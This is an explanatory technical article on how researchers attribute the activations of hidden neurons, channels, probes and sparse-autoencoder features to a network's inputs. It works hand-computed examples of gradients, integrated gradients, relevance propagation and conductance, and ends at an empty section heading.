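# Explaining a neural network's internal activations: how researchers trace what drives hidden neurons

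## What it means to explain a hidden unit

A neural network computes its output from its input through a series of layers. The input might be a photograph or a passage of text, and the output a label or the next word. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron calculates a single number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers because someone who uses the network never sees their activations. Most explanation methods score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. A smaller group of methods instead scores how much each part contributed to the activation of a hidden neuron, or to some other quantity inside the network.

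Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They took a photograph that VGG16, an image classifier, labels "sports car" and found the two units in one of its middle layers with the most influence on that label. Then they measured how strongly each pixel influenced those two units. The most influential pixels lay on the wheel and the side of the car. A map of each pixel's influence on the label itself was more diffuse.

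VGG16 is a convolutional network, which means most of its layers apply small filters at every position of the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. One channel might respond to curved edges, with each neuron's activation indicating how strongly a curved edge is present at one spot.

### Cutting the network

Suppose the cut comes after layer $l$. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at that layer when the input is $x$, and $g$ for everything the network computes afterwards, so that the whole network is $F(x) = g(h(x))$. Unit $k$ is then a function of the input alone:

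$$f_k(x) = h_k(x).$$

Removing $g$ leaves a smaller model that takes the same input and has the unit as its output, so methods designed for final outputs work on hidden units with little change. Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, the manual page for part of a widely used software library, describes the neuron version of one such method, integrated gradients, as the ordinary method with the neuron in place of the output.

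The target, meaning the quantity to explain, has to be one number per input, because attribution divides a single quantity among the parts of the input. The user therefore has to specify which neuron to explain. In the manual's example, the first layer has 12 channels of 32 by 32 positions, which makes 12,288 neurons, and the index (4, 1, 2) selects the neuron in channel 4, row 1, column 2. A user who selects a range of neurons gets an explanation of their sum. The user also chooses whether to explain the value that enters the layer or the value that leaves it. This choice matters because many layers apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a ReLU output of zero may have had an input of −0.1 or −30, and only an explanation of the value before the ReLU can show what made it negative.

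In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers either explain the activation at one token, often the last one before the model's answer, or combine the activations across tokens.

A unit does not have to be a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it as "any scalar function of network inputs" and leaves out larger components such as attention heads, which produce many numbers at once. *Attribution Parameterization*, documentation for the TruLens software library, calls the same thing a "quantity of interest", typically the output of one neuron or a sum over several.

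### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Single neurons are often poor targets for explanation, even though they are the obvious ones, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found examples in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. Neuron 1929 was highly active on lipstick and on wild boars, and neuron 1506 responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) presents these results as typical of attempts to interpret individual neurons.

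An attribution for neuron 1929 on a photograph of lipstick would presumably highlight the lipstick. That would be correct for that photograph, but it would not show that the neuron also responds to boars. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a common model of such a neuron as an "OR" of several concepts. Under this model, a description that names only one of the concepts is too narrow.

One proposed cause is superposition: the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input such as "mentions a dog". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single hidden value

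$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A later layer can recover the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both features are present, since they then cancel and $h$ is zero. If each feature independently occurs on one input in a hundred, both occur on one in ten thousand. Sharing a unit therefore causes few errors when features are rare, so training can favor it when a network must represent many of them.

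A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues point out that this mixing comes from the choice of coordinate system and that rotating back undoes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it.

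Some neurons in language models appear to mix unrelated concepts only because they respond to a word with several meanings. A neuron that is active for both "lender" and "riverside" contexts, for example, may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested for this by comparing pairs with the same word and different meanings against pairs with different words and the same meaning. Shared words produced more overlap than shared meanings in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

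### Directions, probes and learned features

If the meaningful quantities are spread across neurons, it makes sense to choose a target that gathers them up again. The usual choices are these, with $h(x)$ as before:

| Target | Its value on input $x$ |
|---|---|
| One neuron | $h_j(x)$ |
| A channel's average | the mean of the channel's activations over all positions |
| A direction | $w \cdot h(x)$, a weighted sum of the layer's neurons |
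| A probe score | $w \cdot h(x) + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | $\sigma(w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i)$, with $w_i$ and $b_i$ learned without labels |

A direction is a fixed set of weights over the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations. They might label a few thousand statements as true or false, fit the probe's weights, and then try to explain its score. Because researchers add the probe to the network, an explanation of its score covers both the network up to layer $l$ and the probe itself.

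Sparse autoencoders do without the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that takes in the activations of one layer, re-expresses them as a much longer list of features, and rebuilds the original activations from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the training objective as rewarding both an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ and sparsity, so that most entries of $z$ are zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is one number per input and can serve as a target. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a single concept.

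That hope holds only in part. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36% of the sparse autoencoder features they examined blended different senses of a word. The autoencoder also reconstructs the layer's activations imperfectly, so its features describe an approximation of the layer. Shi and colleagues give reason to doubt the usual scores, reporting that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Even so, learned features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, which is why so much recent work tries to explain them.

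A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it stands in for a step of the computation instead of reconstructing activations at one point in the network. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains an MLP block, which processes every token position separately. A transcoder takes the block's input and learns to produce its output using sparse features. These features are also single numbers, and they can be targets in the same way.

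### Three questions about the same unit

Once there is a unit, people ask three things about it, and the answers are easy to mix up:

- What in the input drives the unit?
- What does the unit do to the final output?
- How much of the input's effect on the output passes through the unit?

Let $y$ be the hidden unit, $x_i$ one part of the input and $F$ the output. For small changes, the effect of $x_i$ on the unit is $\partial y / \partial x_i$, and the effect of the unit on the output is $\partial F / \partial y$. By the chain rule, the effect of $x_i$ on $F$ through the unit is the product of the two.

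Different ways of measuring a hidden unit's effect can disagree even about its sign. Consider a network with one input $x$, one hidden unit $y = -x$ and output $F = 2y$. When $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the unit falls by 1. Each increase of 1 in the unit raises the output by 2, so the input's effect through the unit is −2. Reporting 2 as the unit's contribution on this input would get the sign wrong. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) criticises an earlier importance measure for this kind of error. The paper's measure, conductance, multiplies the input's effect on the unit by the unit's effect on the output, and adds up these products along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

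In another of their toy networks, a hidden unit can be active without contributing to the output. The unit copies the input, $y = x$, and the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$. At $x = 0.9$ the unit's activation is 0.9, which the input fully explains. The output is zero there and at every point on the path from the baseline of 0, so the unit's conductance is zero.

Explaining a hidden unit here means saying what in the input drives it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this an input-based explanation and describe its goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. Software categories can mix such explanations with measures of a unit's effect on the output. For example, Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* defines "neuron attribution" as the contribution of each input feature to a hidden neuron's activation, but it also lists neuron conductance under that heading, which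 measures the effect on the final output that flows through the neuron. A user who wants to know why a neuron was active needs a different method from the list.

In real models, too, what activates a unit can differ from what the unit affects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features had a coherent cluster of input tokens, but almost none had a coherent cluster of output tokens. The pattern reversed later in the network, and by the final layer over half the features had a coherent output cluster. The split did not appear in two Gemma-2 models, which use the same token vectors to read text and to score the next token. The test also covers only features that line up with particular tokens. Still, in the Llama model, a list of the inputs that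 activate a late feature would be little help in explaining what the feature does.

### Why anyone asks, and what the answer leaves open

One reason to look inside a model is that it can carry information that never appears in its output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of research-planning conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. No character stated any credentials, but a probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance and 32% for a baseline that used only surface features of the text. An explanation of the model's next sentence might not include the partner's level at all, whereas an explanation of the probe score could show which of the partner's phrases revealed it.

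The other reason is that one output can have several internal causes. A sentiment classifier may mark a review as negative because it contains "dreadful" or because it contains "not good", and different units are involved in each case. Dhamdhere and colleagues found separate units for negation in such a network. In the sports-car example, too, the label depended on one unit for the wheel and another for the side of the car.

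Knowing what activates a unit does not show that the model uses it. Okamoto and Sarti tested this by taking the difference between a model's activations with an expert partner and with a less expert one, and adding it at a chosen layer. They measured how far this moved a fixed readout at the last layer, on a scale where 1 means that the whole difference got through. The result was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe did best, and 0.86 at layer 36. By layer 40 the probe was close to chance, but the added difference had almost its full effect. The test covered one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the exact layers should be treated with caution. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch, in both directions, for image models that count objects.

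In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B in two ways: by how closely they aligned with a probe for truthfulness, and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features still had the larger effect, but the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features may affect the answers more than the first figures suggest.

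A high activation is, by itself, weak evidence that a hidden unit affects the model's prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an image classifier one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. The size of a filter's activation correlated with that fall at only 0.07, while its conductance correlated at 0.79. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from "the feature is encoded" to "the account predicts what happens under new interventions". Even an accurate explanation of what drives a unit does not reach the upper levels, because those require researchers to change the unit and observe the model's behaviour.

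Researchers have several kinds of evidence about what drives a unit. They can calculate from the network itself how much each part of an input contributes to the unit's activation, record which natural inputs activate the unit most, edit an input and measure how the activation changes, or generate an input that maximizes the activation. They can also describe the unit's behaviour in words and test the description on new inputs, or trace the unit to the training examples that shaped it.

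## Calculating how each input feature contributes to one unit

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate how a hidden unit's activation depends on each part of the input. There are several formulas for this, and they can give different scores for the same unit on the same input. A network small enough to work out by hand shows where the differences come from. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

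$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-2.5).$$

The input is $x=(3,1)$, so $h_1=2$ and $h_2=2.5$. Where a method needs a baseline, take $(0,0)$, where both units are at zero.

### The gradient

The gradient of unit $k$ is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs:

$$\nabla f_k(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

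Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the activation changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass computes the whole gradient, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the unit back to the input. In the example, the gradient is $(1,-1)$ for $h_1$ and $(1,2)$ for $h_2$, so raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would lower $h_1$ by 0.1 and raise $h_2$ by 0.2.

These gradients measure how the activation responds to small changes around the current input, not how it reached its current value. In $h_2$, $x_2$ has twice the gradient of $x_1$, but $x_1$ is three times as large, so $x_1$ adds 3 to the weighted sum inside the ReLU while $x_2$ adds 2.

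The gradient is also zero wherever the unit's output is flat. At the input $(1, 0.5)$, the weighted sum in $h_2$ is 0.5 below the threshold, so the unit is off and its gradient is $(0,0)$, the same as if neither input affected the unit. This also happens when a unit levels off at its maximum. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example that amounts to $z=\min(2x,1)$ at $x=1$ (the paper prints "max", but only "min" levels off as the text describes). The gradient there is zero, even though only $x$ could have raised $z$ from 0 to 1.

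### Gradient times input

A simple repair is to multiply each partial derivative by the value of the input:

$$x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

For $h_1$ this gives $(3,-1)$, which sums to the activation of 2. For $h_2$ it gives $(3,2)$, which sums to 5, twice the activation.

The missing piece is the bias of −2.5. Around any typical input, a network of ReLUs behaves like a linear function, so that

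$$f_k(x)=\nabla f_k(x)\cdot x+c,$$

where $c$ collects the effect of the biases. Gradient times input scores only the part that multiplies $x$, so its scores add up to $f_k(x)-c$. For $h_2$ that is $2.5+2.5=5$. The first 2.5 of the weighted sum did nothing except cancel the bias, but the method credits the inputs with all of it.

The contributions $(3,2)$ correctly split the change in the value entering the ReLU, which rises by 5, from −2.5 at the baseline to 2.5 at the input. Their sum is too large only for the value leaving the ReLU, which rises from 0 to 2.5.

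### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that collects gradients along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and the score of input $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

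On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, the weighted sum in $h_1$ is $2\alpha$, which is positive from the start. The gradient is therefore $(1,-1)$ throughout, and the scores are $(3,-1)$, as before. In $h_2$ the weighted sum is $5\alpha-2.5$, which stays negative until $\alpha=0.5$. The gradient is $(0,0)$ for the first half of the path and $(1,2)$ for the second half, so its average is $(0.5,1)$. Multiplying by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives scores of $(1.5,1)$, which add up to 2.5. The method splits the bias between the two inputs in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum.

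Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Captum uses 50 by default, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) cites a recommendation of 20 to 300. Using too few steps causes errors. For example, if we use five evenly spaced steps for $h_2$ and take the gradient at the end of each, the unit is on at three of the five points, and the scores are $(1.8,1.2)$. They sum to 3 instead of the activation of 2.5, which is a sign that more steps are needed.

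In a language model, each token enters the network as a long vector, and every number in that vector gets its own score. Adding up each token's scores gives one score per token and leaves the total unchanged.

The main weakness of integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline for $h_2$ were $(3,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$. The unit would start at 0.5, only $x_2$ would change along the path, and the scores would be $(0,2)$. With a baseline of $(1,1)$, the unit would also start at 0.5, but only $x_1$ would change, and the scores would be $(2,0)$. Both sets of scores are correct, but each explains the unit's activation only relative to its baseline.

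In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the image. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird. They list remedies other researchers have tried, such as averaging results from a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines.

A classifier's score for "sports car" is usually close to zero on a black baseline image, so the attributions account for nearly all of the output. A hidden unit, however, may be quite active on that image. If the unit responds to darkness, the black image may activate it more than any photograph does, and integrated gradients will then explain the decrease in activation from the baseline to the photograph. Checking the unit's activation on the baseline before reading the map shows whether this is the case.

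### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. The list below gives them as Lundstrom and colleagues state them, with the hidden unit as the function.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to $f_k(x)-f_k(x')$ |
| Linearity | The scores for $a f+b g$ are $a$ times those for $f$ plus $b$ times those for $g$ |
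| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in one input and the activation differs too, that input gets a nonzero score |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the unit gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as in the example of the unit that levels off, and gradient times input violates completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies all six properties. Because it satisfies linearity, the user can score a weighted combination of units by taking the same weighted combination of their individual scores.

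The axioms leave more freedom than the original paper claimed, because a path from the baseline to the input doesn't have to be straight. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ afterwards, $h_2$ rises by 0.5 and then by 2, so the contributions are $(0.5,2)$. If $x_2$ moves first, the unit stays off until $x_1$ moves, so the contributions are $(2.5,0)$, which also add up to 2.5.

Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, the basis of SHAP, another popular attribution method. Here the average is $(1.5,1)$, which happens to match integrated gradients. If the bias were −1, integrated gradients would give $(2.4,1.6)$ and the Shapley value would be $(2.5,1.5)$.

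Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They relied on a theorem about sharing costs among customers, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim fails for neural networks, where neither restriction holds. Their counterexample uses the function $x_1x_2$ and a path from the baseline $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to the input $(1,0)$. Attribution along this path gives $x_1$ a score of $+1$ and $x_2$ a score of $-1$. It satisfies all four axioms, but the negative score is impossible for any path, or average of paths, on which the inputs only move toward their final values.

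To exclude such detours, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the function never decreases as the inputs move from their baseline values to their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths without detours. The proof extends to ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

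That still leaves many methods besides integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Someone who doesn't already want symmetric monotonicity has little reason to prefer the straight-line path, apart from its simplicity.

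The axioms also don't guarantee stable scores. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs, there may be no fixed limit on how fast the scores change with the input, so two nearly identical photographs could get noticeably different maps for the same unit.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't use a path. It starts with an amount of "relevance" at the target, usually equal to its activation, and passes this back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the basic rule is

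$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For $h_2$, the contributions are 3 and 2, and the relevance to divide is 2.5. The inputs receive three fifths and two fifths of it, or $(1.5,1)$. This matches integrated gradients because there is only one ReLU and it is off at the baseline. If the sum in the denominator also includes the bias, the inputs receive $(3,2)$, the same as gradient times input, and the bias receives −2.5. The rule has many variants, and the user has to choose one.

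Relevance propagation also breaks implementation invariance, because it can give different scores for networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes $h_2$ in two steps, first $u=x_1-2.5$ and $v=2x_2$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$. On the input $(3,1)$, $u$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 2, so they receive 0.5 and 2 of the relevance. If the bias gets no share, all of this relevance passes to the inputs, and their scores are $(0.5,2)$ instead of the original network's $(1.5,1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5,1)$ for both networks.

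The rule also produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and 2.9, $h_1$ is only 0.1. If a later layer assigns it a relevance of 1, the rule gives 30 to $x_1$ and −29 to $x_2$. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to limit the scores' size, but the scores then no longer add up exactly.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adapts relevance propagation to hidden units. The ordinary procedure already computes a relevance for every hidden channel on its way from the output to the input, but its final map combines them all. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel and produces a map for that channel. If the channel encodes a concept, the map shows where that concept appears and matters for the prediction.

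Propagating relevance from the output through a channel shows how input features affect the output via that channel, which is slightly different from showing what activates the channel. For a single neuron, the two maps differ only by a constant factor. If the output is $F=2h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$ has a relevance of −2.5 for it, passing that relevance back gives $(-1.5,-1)$, which is the neuron's own map with the sign reversed. A channel, however, has a neuron at every position, each with its own relevance to the output. A channel for fur might be equally active on a dog and on a rug, but its map for the label "dog" could leave the rug almost blank. Starting the propagation at the channel explains the activation itself.

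Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation (both from 2014), also send a signal backward from a unit to the image. They follow the same route as the gradient but discard negative signals at each ReLU, and guided backpropagation also blocks the signal at units that are off. For example, if a unit in the next layer computes $F=2h_1-h_2$, its true gradient is $2(1,-1)-(1,2)=(1,-4)$. The signal that reaches $h_2$ is −1, so both methods drop it and produce $(2,-2)$, which leaves out the fact that $h_2$ lowers $F$.

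The resulting pictures tend to be sharper than gradient maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel argued in 2018 that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, largely regardless of which class score they start from. A sharp outline of a dog is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to dogs.

### Internal influence and conductance

Internal influence and conductance measure a unit's effect on the network's output. They are easy to confuse with methods that calculate how input features contribute to the unit, because the formulas look very similar.

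Internal influence, from Leino and colleagues, is the average gradient of the output with respect to the unit over a chosen distribution of inputs $P$:

$$\chi_k=\int\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_k}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx,$$

where $g$ is the part of the network after the unit. With $F=2h_1-h_2$, the influence of $h_1$ is 2 and that of $h_2$ is −1, whatever $P$ is. Leino and colleagues proved that this is the only measure that satisfies their own axioms. One of these requires that in a linear model the influence of an input is its coefficient. Another requires that influence depend only on how the model behaves on the inputs in $P$, since behaviour on unnatural inputs is unpredictable. Integrated gradients offers no such protection, because a path from a black image to a photograph passes through dim pictures unlike anything in the training data.

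Conductance starts from integrated gradients for the output and separates out the part that flows through one unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^k(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\cdot\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Apart from the factor $\partial F/\partial h_k$, this is integrated gradients for the unit. In the example the factor is 2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$ all along the path, so conductance just multiplies the unit's scores:

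| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| $x_2$ | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

The grand total equals the output, $2\cdot2-2.5=1.5$. The right-hand column is what integrated gradients gives for $F$ directly, and the bottom row is the total conductance of each unit.

Mixing the two up gives the wrong sign in the column for $h_2$. Both inputs raise $h_2$, but both have negative conductance through it because $h_2$ lowers the output. In larger networks the factor usually varies along the path as well. Conductance then weights each rise in the unit by how much that rise changed the output, so its map can differ from the unit's own map in shape as well as in sign.

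The influence measure can also explain a unit, by treating the unit as the function and measuring how the inputs influence it. Averaged over the line from baseline to input, the influence on $h_2$ is $(0.5,1)$. Integrated gradients multiplies these values by each input's difference from the baseline, which gives $(1.5,1)$. The influence of $x_2$ is higher because the unit is more sensitive to it, but $x_1$ has the higher attribution because it changed by more. In Captum, one setting controls whether to multiply by the difference from the baseline, so it is easy to get one measure while expecting the other.

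Dhamdhere and colleagues also objected that internal influence violates completeness. Leino and colleagues replied that completeness is a requirement for dividing up a quantity, and they saw no reason to demand it of a measure of sensitivity. Their reply is fair as far as the definitions go, but in the experiments conductance was the better guide to which units matter for a prediction.

In the filter-removal test that Dhamdhere and colleagues ran, the drop in the score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance but only 0.49 with internal influence. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the predicted label for only 5 of 100 images. When filters were chosen by conductance, removing 3.7 on average was enough to change the label. The gradient multiplied by the unit's activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but the researchers warn that the test favours this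 measure because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. They also trained small classifiers on only five filters. Filters with high conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for gradient times activation and 49% for internal influence.

The inventors of conductance produced all of these results using one image network. The results concern how much a unit matters to the output, not whether a map of the inputs that drive the unit is correct.

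Conductance was slow in its original form, which is why the removal test stopped at 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut for the total conductance of a unit. Summing over the inputs and applying the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}^k(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\cdot\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

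This is integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input, except that the path is the one the activations follow as the real input moves in a straight line. A program only has to record the unit's activation at each step, multiply each change by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and add up the results. In the example, $h_2$ rises from 0 to 2.5 while the gradient stays at −1, which gives −2.5. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, an activation can rise and then fall, so a hidden layer's path can reverse direction, which their extra axiom rules out for inputs.

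The shortcut does not break the result down by input. Calculating that breakdown for a whole layer takes one backward pass per neuron at every step. A layer of 12,288 neurons at 50 steps would need 614,400 passes, compared with 50 for a single neuron.

Even with the shortcut, Shrikumar and colleagues needed 564 seconds with 10 steps on a small digit classifier, though they thought better batching would speed it up. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with their baseline values and needs no integral, took 15 seconds. Its scores also predicted the effect of resetting neurons in the second convolutional layer more accurately, with an average error of 146, compared with 256 for the integral. Multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the baseline worked as well as the integral in this test, but the researchers caution that it may not elsewhere, because a single gradient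 fails when units level off. Like relevance propagation, DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

As a compromise for cases where only part of an image matters, Lundstrom and colleagues add up the conductance from the pixels in a chosen patch, which requires only the change in each unit as that patch moves along the path. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked units by their contribution from the patch around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the attribution map shifted to the left-hand light. When they instead removed the top 1% ranked by ordinary conductance, the map scattered. This result comes from one photograph, but it suggests that the breakdown by input contains information that the totals lose.

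### What the scores cannot predict

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the activation. That doesn't follow. Consider two units with a single input:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad b(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 2 at $x=2$, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 2 for each. But $b$ rises to 3 at $x=1$ and then falls, so increasing $x$ slightly from 2 would raise $a$ and lower $b$.

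Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and adjusts it between there and the baseline until it gives the chosen score.

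It follows that no rule for reading the score can reliably separate two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The theorem expresses this as

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of recognising each kind correctly. A coin flip already reaches that limit.

The theorem is about a model's output, but a hidden unit is also a function of the input, so the argument should carry over to any unit that could have computed a wide enough range of functions. Units several layers deep in a ReLU network generally qualify. A first-layer unit doesn't, because it is a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum, like $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its value can't both rise and fall along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

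What the theorem rules out is using the score alone to predict how the unit responds to nearby inputs. A score of zero doesn't show that the unit ignores an input, either. Several things survive:

- The scores still divide the change in activation between baseline and input, which is all that completeness ever promised.
- The plain gradient still identifies which inputs the unit is sensitive to, provided the changes are small enough. This is a case where the cruder method is the more reliable one.
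- A researcher can change the input and measure the activation directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to ten pixels over 90% of the time with no false alarms, for models whose output can't change too abruptly. A hidden unit makes this cheaper, since the evaluation can stop at the unit's layer.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether their worst-case theorem matters for networks that people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. These tests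 used final outputs and single pixels, so the exact results may not hold for hidden units or larger regions of an image, but they suggest that the theorem is relevant in practice.

### From learned features to tokens

Recent work applies the same calculations to sparse autoencoder features. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, did this with a language model that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They trained an autoencoder on the 22nd and last layer of the model, gave each feature $a_j$ an importance $\psi_j$ for the diagnosis, and passed the importance back to the input:

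$$\Phi_i=\sum_j\psi_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activations and $x_i$ is one number in the vectors that represent the tokens. Setting $\psi_j=1$ for one feature and 0 for the rest leaves only that feature's gradient, which shows what drives it. With the diagnostic weights, the formula combines what drives each feature with how much that feature matters to the output, as conductance does.

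The formula also can't explain a feature whose gradient is zero. The autoencoder that worked best in this study keeps only the largest few features on each input and sets the others to zero. A feature that ranks just below these has a gradient of zero, so the formula can't show which tokens nearly activated it. According to the paper, integrated gradients or SHAP can replace the gradient at this step.

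Mamalakis and colleagues judged their explanations mainly by stability, meaning how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. On one standard measure, where lower is better, their full method scored 1.6 on Alzheimer's cases and 1.0 on controls with the autoencoder, compared with about 5.1 on both without it. Gradient times activation scored about 5.6 with or without the autoencoder, so the autoencoder alone made almost no difference. The gain appeared only when they added a second network that combines several attribution methods, and that network's training objective includes the stability measures. Scores based on learned features can therefore be made more stable, but these measures would not detect a stable explanation that identifies the wrong tokens.

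## Explaining sums, averages and weighted combinations of units

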